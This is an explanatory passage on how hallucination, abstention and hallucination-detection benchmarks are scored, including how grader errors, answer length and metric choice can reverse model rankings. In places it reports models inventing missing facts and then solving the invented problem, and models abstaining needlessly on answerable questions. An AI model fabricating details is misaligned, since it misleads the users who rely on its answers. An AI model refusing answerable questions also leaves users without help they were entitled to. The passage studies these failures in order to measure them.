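The researchers gave grading models two kinds of prompt. Under one, a hallucination was any claim the reference doesn't support. Under the other, extra details were hallucinations only if they were false. The counts below are totals across the three models that wrote the answers.

| Source of the labels | Right answers marked wrong (of 499) | Wrong answers marked right (of 401) |
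|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L, threshold fitted to human labels | 63 | 195 |
| Entailment by the reference | 468 | 6 |
| GPT-5.4, "not supported" prompt | 381 | 4 |
| GPT-5.4, "false details" prompt | 76 | 47 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, "not supported" prompt | 84 | 43 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, "false details" prompt | 54 | 58 |

With the first prompt, GPT-5.4 rejected three quarters of the right answers. It was following its instructions, which also prohibited outside knowledge. Claude Opus 4.7 applied the same prompt much more loosely, so an evaluator can't predict the labels from the prompt's wording alone.

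Valjakka and colleagues also tried short and detailed versions of both prompts with GPT-5-mini. The definition of a hallucination made a large difference, but the amount of detail made little. ROUGE-L was relatively good at accepting correct answers here because the fitted thresholds were between 0.03 and 0.07, far below the usual 0.3.

A second annotator labelled 300 of the answers and disagreed with the first on 29, or about 10 percent. The best grading models disagreed with the first annotator on 12 to 14 percent of all the answers. The study used the first annotator's labels as the standard, so some of the models' apparent grading errors may be the annotator's mistakes.

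An evaluation also needs a rule for scoring refusals. Valjakka and colleagues don't count "I am not sure" as a hallucination, whereas Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Progress*, count every refusal as one. A detector that gives refusals low confidence would score better when refusals count as hallucinations.

### When label errors favour a score

Wrong labels do limited harm if they have nothing to do with the confidence scores. Let a be the share of really right answers among those labelled right, and b their share among those labelled wrong. If the grader's errors are unrelated to the scores, then

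measured AUROC = 0.5 + (a − b) × (true AUROC − 0.5)

For example, if half the answers are right and the grader mislabels 10 percent of the right answers and 10 percent of the wrong ones, a is 0.9 and b is 0.1. Two methods with true AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.70 then score 0.74 and 0.66, so both look worse than they are but keep their order.

The ranking of uncertainty methods can change if grading errors and uncertainty scores depend on the same factor. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) prove that such a shared bias skews AUROC, and they identify answer length as its main source in practice. Both sequence likelihood and ROUGE-L favour short answers.

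A small example shows how a ranking of methods can reverse. An evaluator scores eight answers against one-word references, using ROUGE-L with a threshold of 0.3. Only the correct answers contain the reference word, but those with six or more words are still marked wrong.

| Answer | Words | Really | ROUGE-L label | Share of samples that agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | right | right | 0.9 |
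| 2 | 2 | right | right | 0.6 |
| 3 | 3 | wrong | wrong | 0.5 |
| 4 | 4 | wrong | wrong | 0.3 |
| 5 | 9 | right | wrong | 1.0 |
| 6 | 10 | wrong | wrong | 0.7 |
| 7 | 12 | right | wrong | 0.8 |
| 8 | 14 | wrong | wrong | 0.4 |

The agreement score in the last column can be compared with a crude brevity score that gives shorter answers higher confidence. With the true labels, agreement ranks the right answer above the wrong one in 15 of 16 pairs, an AUROC of 0.94, while brevity does so in 11 pairs, an AUROC of 0.69. With the ROUGE-L labels, which wrongly reject two right answers, only answers 1 and 2 count as right. Agreement then orders 8 of 12 pairs correctly, for an AUROC of 0.67, and brevity orders all 12 correctly, for an AUROC of 1, so the two labeling errors make the worse method look perfect. If the grader had instead wrongly rejected the two short right answers, agreement would have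 scored 0.92 and brevity 0.25.

Santilli and colleagues found this pattern in real data. They tested eight confidence scores with seven ways of labelling answers, on four models and four datasets. Answer length was a competitive confidence score when the labels were based on word overlap or text-embedding similarity, but it came last when the labels came from grading models. Four people also labelled each of 450 answers, and the grading models' labels agreed most closely with theirs.

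Janiak and colleagues compared ROUGE-L labels with labels from GPT-4o-mini. The table gives the AUROCs of five detectors for Mistral-7B's answers to NQ-Open questions. EigenScore and effective rank measure how varied the model's internal activations are.

| Detector | ROUGE-L labels | Grading-model labels |
|---|---|---|
| Effective rank | 0.925 | 0.678 |
| EigenScore | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 |
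| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.718 | 0.645 |

Semantic entropy moved from fourth place to first. The paper gives the fall in perplexity as 45.9 percent, but this is the difference divided by the lower figure. As a share of the original 0.852, the fall is 31 percent. Effective rank and EigenScore lost much of their apparent advantage, and both correlated strongly with answer length (0.80 and 0.89 for Mistral). Repeating the sentences in Mistral's answers, which adds no information, raised an AUROC of 0.852 under ROUGE-L labels to 0.964.

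This was one of the most extreme cases. For Llama-3.1-8B, the average AUROCs of perplexity and semantic entropy were about 0.01 higher with the grading model's labels. The gaps tended to narrow when the prompt included five worked examples, probably because the answers then looked more like the reference answers.

Wrong answers did tend to be longer, so the link between length and error is not just a grading artefact. With five examples in the prompt and GPT-4o-mini labelling the answers, the average length of the sampled answers detected Mistral's errors with an AUROC of 0.713, compared with 0.732 for semantic entropy and 0.635 for perplexity. A new confidence score should therefore at least detect errors better than answer length does.

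Grading models reduce the length problem but don't remove it. In the study by Valjakka and colleagues, the three best graders disagreed with the human annotator on 4 to 5 percent of answers of up to 32 tokens, and on 18 to 19 percent of complete answers of 96 tokens or more.

A grading model can also bias grades and confidence scores in the same direction, and Santilli and colleagues warn against using the same model for both. If the model has wrongly learned that sotorasib targets G12D, it may rate that answer as true and also grade it as correct, so the error would count as a confident correct answer. Including a reference answer in the grading prompt makes this less likely, but only comparing the grades with human labels would show how often it happens.

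## Benchmarks in which the model decides whether to answer

Several benchmarks let the model decide whether to answer and tally its responses. Some contain questions with known answers that the model may lack, such as the year of an obscure treaty. Others contain questions that can't be answered well because the answer is unknown, a necessary detail is missing, or the question assumes something false.

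*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a question with a missing detail. A dog's owner has a prescription for 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram and asks how much to give, without saying what the dog weighs. Medical knowledge alone can't determine the dose, so every model should point out that the weight is missing. The treaty question is different because a model that remembers the year should give it.

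The treaty question requires a model to roughly judge how reliable its memory is, while the dog question requires careful reading. A model may answer "I don't know" to the first but make up a weight for the dog. Anthropic tests these abilities separately, with one section on factual hallucinations and another on false premises in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview (a developer's report on how it tested the model). *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) also separates both from refusals of harmful requests, because those refusals come from a policy and not from uncertainty.

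### SimpleQA and its F-score

In 2024, Jason Wei and colleagues at OpenAI published SimpleQA, the best-known test of whether a model abstains from questions it can't answer correctly. Each question asks for one short fact that shouldn't change over time, and the researchers chose questions that were hard for GPT-4. The standard prompt contains only the question and doesn't mention abstaining. A grading model marks each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted.

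One of the benchmark's summary figures is an F-score, the harmonic mean of accuracy and the share of right answers among those given. With C right and E wrong answers to N questions, this comes to

F = 2C / (N + C + E)

The F-score gives little reason to abstain. An additional answer with probability p of being right adds, on average, 2p to the numerator and 1 to the denominator, so it raises the F-score whenever p is more than half its current value. In the experiment by Kalai and colleagues, GPT-5-mini had an F-score of 0.23, so it would have gained by giving any answer that was more than 12 percent likely to be right.

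The table applies several measures to the same replies from GPT-5-mini and o4-mini. AA-Omniscience, a later benchmark, uses the last two.

| Measure | Formula | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | C / N | 20.6% | 16.0% |
| Wrong answers to all questions | E / N | 76.8% | 20.8% |
| Selective risk | E / (C + E) | 78.9% | 56.5% |
| F-score | 2C / (N + C + E) | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| Net score | 100 × (C − E) / N | −56 | −5 |
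| "Hallucination rate" | E / (N − C) | 97% | 25% |

GPT-5-mini does better on every metric except accuracy, by margins that range from almost nothing to a factor of four. More than half of the answers it gave were wrong, although its "hallucination rate" is only 25 percent.

In 2025, researchers at Google released SimpleQA Verified, a selection of 1,000 SimpleQA questions. They wanted to remove wrong reference answers and near-duplicate questions, and to balance the topics. The scoring is much the same, so the F-score still gives models only a weak incentive to abstain.

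### AA-Omniscience

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, launched the AA-Omniscience benchmark in November 2025. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes its 6,000 questions, which cover 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science and mathematics. An automated system built on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, then revised or discarded the unclear ones. For example, it changed "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" to ask for a Privy Council case decided in 2020. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that the wording may favor GPT-5 and related models.

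Models answer without tools or documents. The prompt, unlike SimpleQA's, tells a model to say so if it doesn't know the answer, because "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer". But the prompt falls short of an open rubric because it doesn't state the penalty for a wrong answer. A model therefore can't infer from it that answering breaks even at a 50 percent chance of being right.

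A grading model, Gemini 2.5 Flash in the original version, sorts the replies into four groups. In one question, the tested model must give the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, and the reference answer is 24.8.

| Reply | Grade |
|---|---|
| "24.8" | correct |
| "25" | partially correct |
| "28.0" | incorrect |
| "I'm not certain" | not attempted |

Some borderline cases are graded oddly. If a model replies that it doesn't know who proposed a thought experiment but names two people who might have, the reply counts as not attempted, even if one of the names is right. Under the grading instructions, "100.2 million" is correct when the reference answer is 100 million, but "28.1 million" is only partially correct when the reference answer is 28 million.

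With P partially correct answers and A abstentions, the three main figures are

accuracy = C / (C + P + E + A)

net score = 100 × (C − E) / (C + P + E + A)

hallucination rate = E / (P + E + A)

The net score, officially called the Omniscience Index, runs from −100 to 100. It is the score at an error penalty of 1, multiplied by 100. Partially correct answers count as zero.

Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score at launch, 4.8, and only three of the 36 models scored above zero. A program that declined every question would have placed fourth with a score of 0, since it would have had no right answers to add and no wrong ones to subtract. Jackson and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest that a later version could deduct only half a point for an error. However, the zero seems right to me if a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, because using the models below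 zero was then worse than having no answers to these questions. No model came close to declining every question. The one that declined most often still attempted 42 percent of them, and the next attempted 65 percent.

Scores on AA-Omniscience have risen a great deal in a year. Version 1.1, from October 2026, dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. On this harder set, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* ranks Claude Fable 5.2 first, with a net score of 67 and an accuracy of 79 percent. Training on the published questions probably doesn't explain such scores, because Artificial Analysis keeps most questions private, and across 86 models the public and private scores differed by only 0.2 points on average.

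### How the denominator changes the verdict

Fable 5.2's two figures imply its share of wrong answers, 79 − 67 = 12 percent of all questions. Leaving out abstentions and partially correct answers, 12 of every 91 answers were wrong, or about 13 percent. The benchmark's hallucination rate instead divides by the 21 percent of questions that the model didn't get right, which gives about 57 percent. (Because the published figures are rounded, the true rate could be anywhere from 51 to 63 percent.)

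The same calculation for three models from the 2025 launch gives some surprising comparisons.

| Model | Version | Accuracy | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of right-or-wrong answers | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 1 | 16% | 22% | 58% | 26% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 1 | 36% | 31% | 46% | 48% |
| GPT-5 (high) | 1 | 39% | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1.1 | 79% | 12% | 13% | 57% |

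Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate at launch, less than a third of GPT-5's, because it answered fewer questions. The answers it did give were wrong about as often as GPT-5's. Fable 5.2 has more than twice Haiku's hallucination rate, but its answers are far less likely to be wrong than Haiku's.

A model's hallucination rate can rise when it learns more. Suppose a model gets 50 questions right and 20 wrong, and declines 30. Its hallucination rate is 20/50, or 40 percent. If it then learns the answers to 20 of the questions it used to decline, the rate rises to 20/30, or 67 percent, though it makes no new errors. Wrong reference answers can also raise the rate. If 2 percent of the references were wrong, a model that answered every question truthfully would have an accuracy of 98 percent and a hallucination rate of 100 percent.

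Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* lists hallucination rates from 22 to 94 percent for 26 models. The highest rate, for gpt-oss-20B, means that the model gave a wrong answer to 94 percent of the questions it failed to answer correctly, a group that includes questions it declined to answer. It does not mean that 94 percent of the model's answers were false. The report adds that a lower rate implies a model that is more knowledgeable or better at recognizing when it is unsure. A lower rate implies neither, since a program that always abstains has a rate of zero.

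In the current ranking, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest hallucination rates, both 4 percent, followed by the very small LFM3-1.7B at 8 percent. A model that small probably knows few of the answers. If it got 5 percent of the questions right, an 8 percent rate would mean it answered 8 percent of the remaining questions wrongly, or 7.6 percent of the total. Most of its answers would be wrong, and its hallucination rate would be low because it answered only about one question in eight.

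Carbon is harder to judge. Fable 5.2 has the three highest net scores, at different effort settings, and the third is 64, so Carbon scored at most 64. Carbon's hallucination rate is 4 percent, so its accuracy is at most about 66 percent. It gives far fewer wrong answers than Fable but also fewer right ones. Carbon is the better choice when the penalty for an error is more than about 1.3 points if it gets 65 percent right, or more than about 4 points if it gets 40 percent right.

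The hallucination rate is still useful to a developer who wants to know what a model does when it can't produce the right answer, because it covers only those cases. For choosing a model, the counts of right, wrong and unanswered questions are more informative, and anyone can calculate the other measures from them. Rankings by different measures can differ widely. *Behold Mythos!*, a DeepLearning.AI article, reports that Claude Fable 5 came first on both net score and accuracy but 15th on the hallucination measure.

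### What system cards report

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that, on factual questions without outside sources, Mythos 5.1 abstained less than Mythos 5 and gave both more right and more wrong answers. Its net score was slightly lower, within the margin of error. If the net score is right answers minus wrong ones, the additional right answers roughly matched the additional wrong ones. Answering more often therefore brought no gain at a penalty of 1 per wrong answer, and would have lowered the score at a penalty of 3.

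The April card for Mythos Preview included a multilingual test based on facts that Wikipedia had covered in only one language. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, hugobowne's summary of the card, reports that the model was wrong on 12.1 percent of the questions, the lowest share of any model compared, and unsure on 55.2 percent. If it answered the rest correctly, about 27 percent of its answers were wrong. The summary also reports that its accuracy on SimpleQA Verified was 70.2 percent.

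OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test that uses ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged a factual error. OpenAI gave these conversations to Astra and measured how often its responses contained any error and how often they repeated the flagged one. Astra did substantially better than GPT-5.6 Sol on both measures.

These requests are real, which is an advantage over trivia questions. But OpenAI chose conversations in which earlier models had gone wrong, and some of those mistakes were probably chance errors that a second attempt would avoid. If Sol's errors were among those flagged, the comparison favours Astra. The error rates also don't measure coverage, so a model could lower its rate by saying less. OpenAI warns that the rates are much higher than in ordinary use. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Fortune that the card gave "barely any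 details" about the internal hallucination benchmark and omitted the number of test items.

Few outsiders can compare developers using these benchmarks. Stanford HAI found that nearly all leading developers published results on shared capability tests, but that most entries in its table of shared safety and factuality tests, including SimpleQA, were empty.

### AbstentionBench: questions with no good answer

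Kirichenko and colleagues built AbstentionBench because earlier tests of unanswerable questions each covered only one or two kinds. They searched the research literature, examined 82 datasets and assembled 20. These contain more than 35,000 questions and cover six situations in which a model should abstain.

| Situation | Example |
|---|---|
| Answer unknown | the outcome of a future event |
| False premise | whether leopards with wings fly faster than birds |
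| Stale information | a fact that changed after the model's training |
| Subjective question | a moral dilemma with no agreed solution |
| Missing context | a medical question without the patient's details |
| Unclear intent | a question whose answer depends on an unnamed country |

Stale information belongs with the gaps in a model's knowledge, since other people know the new fact. The other five are problems with the question.

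Most of the datasets also contain answerable questions, often very similar to the unanswerable ones. The researchers made three such datasets from well-known mathematics and science tests. They took problems that state some facts before the final question and kept two versions of each, one complete and one with the facts removed. This gives a clean comparison, but a model that saw the original problem in training might recall the missing facts and answer, which the benchmark would count as a failure to abstain.

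The researchers defined abstention broadly. A reply counts if it asks for the missing detail, expresses serious doubt, sets out several points of view or corrects a false assumption in the question, for example by saying that leopards don't have wings. No list of phrases could catch all of these, so the researchers used a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, as a judge to decide whether each reply was an abstention. Three people also labelled 300 replies. The researchers used half of these to refine the judge and the other half to test it, and its labels matched the human ones 88 percent of the time.

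The main measure is abstention recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains. Averaged over the datasets, Qwen2.5 32B did best with 71 percent, followed by GPT-4o with 69 percent. Size made almost no difference. Llama 3.1 had a recall of 66 percent with 8 billion parameters, 64 percent with 70 billion and 68 percent with 405 billion. The judge makes enough errors that the order of the leading models is unreliable.

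Performance varied enormously between datasets, which the averages do not show. Models were nearly perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers, but on MediQ, which asks medical questions without the patient's details, some had a recall near zero. Accuracy on answerable questions did not reliably predict how well a model abstained. More accurate models abstained better on school mathematics problems but worse on questions about recent events.

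### Does reasoning training make models answer too readily?

The finding that drew the most attention concerned reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. This might help a model notice that a detail is missing. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary chat models they were made from, and also followed a third model family, Tülu 3, through the stages of its training.

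| Starting model | After further training | Accuracy | Abstention recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | DeepSeek R1 Distill | 78% → 81% | 66% → 46% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | s1.1 | 75% → 80% | 71% → 43% |
| Tülu 3 8B | reinforcement learning | 74% → 75% | 53% → 51% |
| Tülu 3 70B | reinforcement learning | 79% → 79% | 67% → 66% |

The first two models lost 20 and 28 percentage points of recall. The paper's "24% on average" is the mean of these two drops, so it is also in percentage points. The loss was more than a third of the starting recall.

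Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that rewarding a model for verifiably correct answers teaches it always to give one. The table only weakly supports that explanation. Tülu lost just 1 or 2 points in the reinforcement-learning step, which used such rewards. The large losses were in DeepSeek R1 Distill and s1.1, which learned by imitating the written reasoning of a stronger model. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model trained with reinforcement learning, had a recall of 66 percent, not far below GPT-4o. The losses may therefore come more from imitating reasoning about problems that all have answers, although Tülu's reinforcement learning was fairly light and two models are a small sample.

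The set-up may also have contributed to the drop. The researchers cut off the reasoning at a fixed length and added a phrase such as "Final Answer:" to make the model conclude, which encourages a definite answer. They had checked the judge only on replies from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, neither of which is a reasoning model. Still, the judge's errors alone are unlikely to explain a drop of 20 points or more, and the examples are convincing because the models often made up the missing facts and then solved the problem they had invented.

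Giving s1.1 a larger reasoning budget raised its accuracy, but abstention stayed the same on one mathematics dataset and got worse on another. The reasoning often expressed doubt that was missing from the final answer. A system prompt listing the situations in which to abstain raised recall for both ordinary and reasoning models without significantly lowering precision.

*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) found a similar pattern in more model families. The chat versions did better at abstaining than at answering, though this result came mainly from four of the six pairs. The reasoning versions had a significantly larger gap in favour of answering. Their chains of thought were at least as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones, so the models reasoned at length without concluding that they should abstain. A larger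 gap doesn't by itself prove that a model is worse at abstaining, because the gap also widens when a model gets better at answering.

### AbstentionBench in 2026

Researchers now use AbstentionBench mostly to evaluate new training methods on open models. They have changed the questions and the judge so often that scores from different papers are seldom comparable.

*TIAR* (2026) keeps the original Llama judge and reports the harmonic mean of precision and recall as its main result. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* uses 100 questions from each of 18 datasets and a newer judge from the Qwen family. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) uses 8,220 questions, of which 44.7 percent are unanswerable. It counts only the exact reply "I don't know" as an abstention for its trained model, but uses the benchmark's judge to identify abstentions by the untrained model. A reply that corrects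 a false premise could therefore count as an abstention for the untrained model but not for the trained one.

Some of the labels are also out of date. Kirichenko and colleagues marked a question about recent events as unanswerable if its answer differed between two lists, from October and December 2024. That was reasonable for the models of the time. Claude Fable 5.1 has training data up to June 2026, so it may well be able to give the December 2024 answer, and abstaining would then be a mistake. Labels for questions about unsolved problems can also become outdated when the problems are solved.

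In a related test, *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) gave three models, including the newer commercial systems GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, questions about images and documents, some of them unanswerable. With an ordinary prompt, the models almost never abstained.

### Counting needless abstentions

Recall by itself rewards a model that declines everything, so a test also needs answerable questions. Two measures use them:

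precision = abstentions on unanswerable questions / all abstentions

needless abstention rate = abstentions on answerable questions / all answerable questions

Suppose a test has 50 unanswerable questions and 50 answerable ones, and a model abstains on 30 of the unanswerable questions and 5 of the answerable ones. Its recall is 30/50, or 60 percent, its precision is 30/35, or 86 percent, and its needless abstention rate is 5/50, or 10 percent.

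Precision depends on the share of questions that are unanswerable. If only 50 of 1,000 real questions are unanswerable, the same model would correctly abstain on 30 and needlessly abstain on 95. Its precision would fall to 24 percent, although its behaviour hadn't changed. The needless abstention rate would still be 10 percent, so it better indicates how annoying the model would be to use.

Kirichenko and colleagues focused on recall because precision was close to 100 percent for most models on most datasets. These precision figures probably understate how often the models abstained needlessly. The judge's prompt included the correct label for each question, with a warning that it might be unreliable. A label marking a question as answerable may make the judge less likely to count a hedged reply as an abstention, which would raise precision. A label marking a question as unanswerable could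 likewise raise recall.

Combining precision and recall in a harmonic mean doesn't fully solve the problem of indiscriminate abstention. On a test with equal numbers of questions that should and shouldn't be answered, a model that always abstains has a recall of 100 percent and a precision of 50 percent, which gives a harmonic mean of 0.67. A model with DeepSeek R1 Distill's recall of 46 percent can score at most 0.63, even if it never abstains needlessly.

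*Knowing When Not to Answer* avoids this by reporting results on the two kinds of question separately, along with a correlation coefficient that is zero when abstention is unrelated to whether a question is answerable. Under a prompt that asked for reasoning and allowed abstention, Claude Sonnet 4.5 handled 64 percent of the answerable image questions and 63 percent of the unanswerable ones correctly. On documents, the figures were 46 and 83 percent. The correlation was lower on documents than on images (0.28 compared with 0.33), even though the model handled more of the unanswerable questions correctly. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) controls the comparison more closely by testing each reason for abstaining on 128 matched pairs, in which one question calls for abstention and the other doesn't.

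A benchmark can mislabel an honest reply even when its answerable questions are well chosen. If a model says "I don't know" to a graduate-level physics question it would have got wrong, AbstentionBench counts the abstention as needless because the question has an answer. SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience would count it as an ordinary abstention, but their scoring can't show whether the model could have answered correctly.

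To find out how often a model abstains when it could have answered correctly, an evaluator has to make it guess. Kalai and colleagues did this in a SimpleQA run that gave GPT-5-mini no credit for abstaining. If the new prompt didn't change the model's other replies much, the results imply that only about one in eleven of its earlier abstentions had withheld a right answer.

A test made up entirely of unanswerable questions can't detect needless abstention. Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, took 100 questions from TruthfulQA, supplied no source text and counted every answer as a hallucination. GPT-4o scored zero with a plain prompt and 100 percent when told to abstain when it lacked sufficient evidence. An external filter that blocked answers that seemed poorly supported scored between 98 and 100 percent with three models. A program that printed "ABSTAIN"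 every time would also have scored 100 percent. The test also penalises true answers, since many TruthfulQA questions are about common misconceptions that a model can correct from memory. It is suitable only for measuring whether abstention is enforced, which is how Hintsanen describes it.

Only 10 of the 50 questions in Hintsanen's main experiment were answerable from the supplied text, so always abstaining would have scored 80 percent. The external filter alone scored 76 to 82 percent, about as accurate overall as a program that never answers, although it did answer the answerable questions. Combining the filter with an instruction to abstain raised the score to between 96 and 98 percent. With GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the combination needlessly declined one of the 10 answerable questions. Ten questions are too few to estimate the true rate of needless refusals precisely, and it could plausibly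 be anywhere from below 1 percent to about 45 percent.

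## Hallucination detection as a classification task

A hallucination detector classifies answers as hallucinated or not. Testing one requires answers whose class is known, but researchers disagree about which answers count as hallucinated.

### What counts as a hallucination

According to *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025), every definition of hallucination must specify three things: a reference world that determines what is true, the part of that world the model is given, and a rule for resolving conflicts between sources. For a summary, the reference world is the source document, the model is given all of it, and the document overrides anything the model learned in training. For a trivia question, the reference world is the real world, and the model is given only the question.

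*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) adds the model's training data as a reference. In its taxonomy, an intrinsic hallucination contradicts the input or adds something the input doesn't support. An extrinsic hallucination is inconsistent with the training data, and often appears when a model fills a gap in its knowledge. The paper treats factuality, meaning agreement with the real world, separately. If a model's training data end in 2023, "Tokyo" is the wrong answer to a question in 2025 about the latest Summer Olympics, but the taxonomy doesn't count it as a hallucination because it agrees with the training data.

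Papers define hallucination and its subtypes differently. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as extrinsic if the supplied document can't verify it, regardless of what the training data contain. Its benchmark, TRIVIA+, counts such claims as hallucinations even when they are true. Farquhar and colleagues define confabulations more narrowly, as wrong answers that vary between samples.

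The table applies these definitions to six cases. A dash means that there is no document to compare with.

| Statement | Test of facts, such as SimpleQA | Test against a document, such as TRIVIA+ | HalluLens | Confabulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong date, contradicted by the training data, same in every sample | yes | – | yes | no |
| Wrong date that changes between samples | yes | – | yes | yes |
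| Common misconception learned from the training data | yes | – | no | no |
| Lucky guess | no | – | no | no |
| True detail that the supplied document lacks | no | yes | yes | no |
| False detail copied from the supplied document | yes | no | unclear | no |

Misconceptions matter most in practice because TruthfulQA, a very common hallucination test, consists largely of questions that invite them. Bang and colleagues therefore reclassify it as a test of factuality. Their definition is principled but hard to apply, because few developers publish their training data and the data contain contradictions. Bang and colleagues also don't count controversial statements as hallucinations if they have some support in the training data, so a single bad web page might be enough to exempt a falsehood.

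None of these definitions counts a lucky guess as a hallucination. A detector that measures uncertainty, such as semantic entropy, should still flag the guess because the model's samples disagree. The test then records a false alarm, although the detector correctly identified a guess.

The last row is unclear for HalluLens because the document conflicts with the training data, and the taxonomy has no rule for which takes precedence.

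Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, define hallucination as answering despite signs inside the model that the question is unanswerable. Before the model writes anything, they subtract its score for the most likely opening of an abstention from its score for the most likely opening of an answer. Across ten models and three question sets, this margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions with a mean AUROC of 0.81, but the models still leaned towards answering 27 percent of the unanswerable questions. The labels record only whether a question is answerable, so a wrong answer to an answerable question doesn't count as a hallucination.

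### Planted errors and natural ones

The easiest way to build a test set is to create the errors deliberately. For the question-answering part of HaluEval, a 2023 benchmark, GPT-3.5 was told to write wrong answers to HotpotQA questions, and these make up half of the 20,000 examples. No one has to label the answers by hand, but some labels are wrong because a model told to write a false answer may accidentally write a true one.

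A more serious problem is that deliberate errors don't look like natural ones. Chen and colleagues compared HaluEval with two sets of natural errors, RAGTruth and their own TRIVIA+. In both sets, models answered questions from supplied documents and people labelled the answers. The table gives F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged answers that really are hallucinated) and recall (the share of hallucinated answers that the detector flags). The last row is calculated from the share of hallucinated answers in each test.

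| Detector | HaluEval | RAGTruth | TRIVIA+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, fine-tuned on labelled answers | 0.996 | 0.671 | 0.663 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a judge | 0.825 | 0.617 | 0.694 |
| SelfCheckGPT, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.869 | 0.346 | 0.675 |
| Flagging every answer | 0.67 | 0.30 | 0.52 |

The fine-tuned detector is almost perfect on planted errors but mediocre on natural ones. SelfCheckGPT, which compares several samples, does little better on RAGTruth than flagging everything.

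Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, tested how well the wording of HaluEval's answers predicts which ones are hallucinated. A crude measure of word overlap with the reference answer had an AUROC of 0.98. A detector in use wouldn't have the reference answer, so this result alone doesn't prove that other detectors relied on wording. Their second test is more convincing. DRIFT, a probe that reads how a model's activations change from layer to layer, had an AUROC of 0.96 on HaluEval's planted errors but only 0.62 when the model answered the questions freely. Length is also a clue, since *The Illusion of Progress* reports that HaluEval's hallucinated answers tend to be longer than the correct ones.

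Finding natural errors requires human annotators, and the work is hard when documents are long. TRIVIA+ has 3,224 answers with documents averaging 9,300 characters, about seven times as long as RAGTruth's. After two rounds of training, its 18 annotators were individually right only about 77 percent of the time, so Chen and colleagues collected up to six labels per sentence. Each answer received the label of its worst sentence. The researchers also chose questions on which a strong model's answer shared few words with the reference, so that annotators would find more errors in the same amount of time. Because of this selection, the 35 percent share of hallucinated answers does not estimate how often these models hallucinate.

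When Chen and colleagues replaced the human annotators' test labels with labels from a language model, the F1 score of a judge based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with three worked examples in its prompt, rose from 0.692 to 0.929.

In a third approach, researchers let the model under study answer ordinary questions and then label its answers. The errors are natural, and the researchers can record the model's probabilities and activations as it writes. But each model produces a different mix of right and wrong answers, so a detector's scores on two models come from different tests.

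*HalluWorld* (2026) avoids uncertain labels by building artificial environments whose full state is known, then asking models about what they have observed. Frontier models made few mistakes about what was directly in view, but still made errors about earlier observations and what would happen next.

### Fresh questions from HalluLens

A fixed test can leak into later models' training data, so Bang and colleagues generate new questions for each evaluation. Their tests measure how often a model hallucinates, not how well a detector works, but they show how to base a test on a model's training data without access to that data.

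PreciseWikiQA uses 5,000 Wikipedia pages, 500 from each of ten levels of difficulty. A page's difficulty depends on how central it is in Wikipedia's network of links, a stand-in for how often its content appears in training data. A language model writes a question and then a short answer from a random section of each page. About 2.8 percent of the reference answers in a checked sample were wrong. Repeated runs with new questions gave nearly the same results, with an average standard deviation of about one percentage point.

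NonExistentRefusal asks about things that don't exist. For 8,000 of its questions, a program recombines parts of real names of animals, plants, bacteria and medicines, producing for example an animal called "Penapis lusitanica". Language models invent another 1,950 names of businesses, events and products, and a web search checks that none of them is real. Any description that treats the thing as real counts as a hallucination. (A further test, LongWiki, asks for long answers and checks them claim by claim.)

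| Model | Declined, PreciseWikiQA | Wrong, of answers given | Right, of all questions | Treated invented things as real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83% | 48% | 9% | 13% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 57% | 27% | 32% | 7% |
| Mistral 7B | 8% | 81% | 17% | 86% |
| GPT-4o | 4% | 45% | 53% | 42% |

These models are from 2024, so the figures are out of date, but they show that the models that declined real questions most often were also the least likely to describe invented things. Reporting only the last column would have made Llama 3.1 8B look far better than GPT-4o.

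Bang and colleagues call every abstention in PreciseWikiQA a "false refusal", on the grounds that the answer was in the training data. Like AbstentionBench's count of needless abstentions, this penalises a model for declining a question it would have got wrong. PreciseWikiQA is also closer in practice to a factual test than the taxonomy suggests. It compares answers with Wikipedia, much as SimpleQA compares them with its own references, but with PreciseWikiQA there is good reason to think that the model has seen the fact.

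### What a detector may see

Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenHalDet*, group detectors by the access they need.

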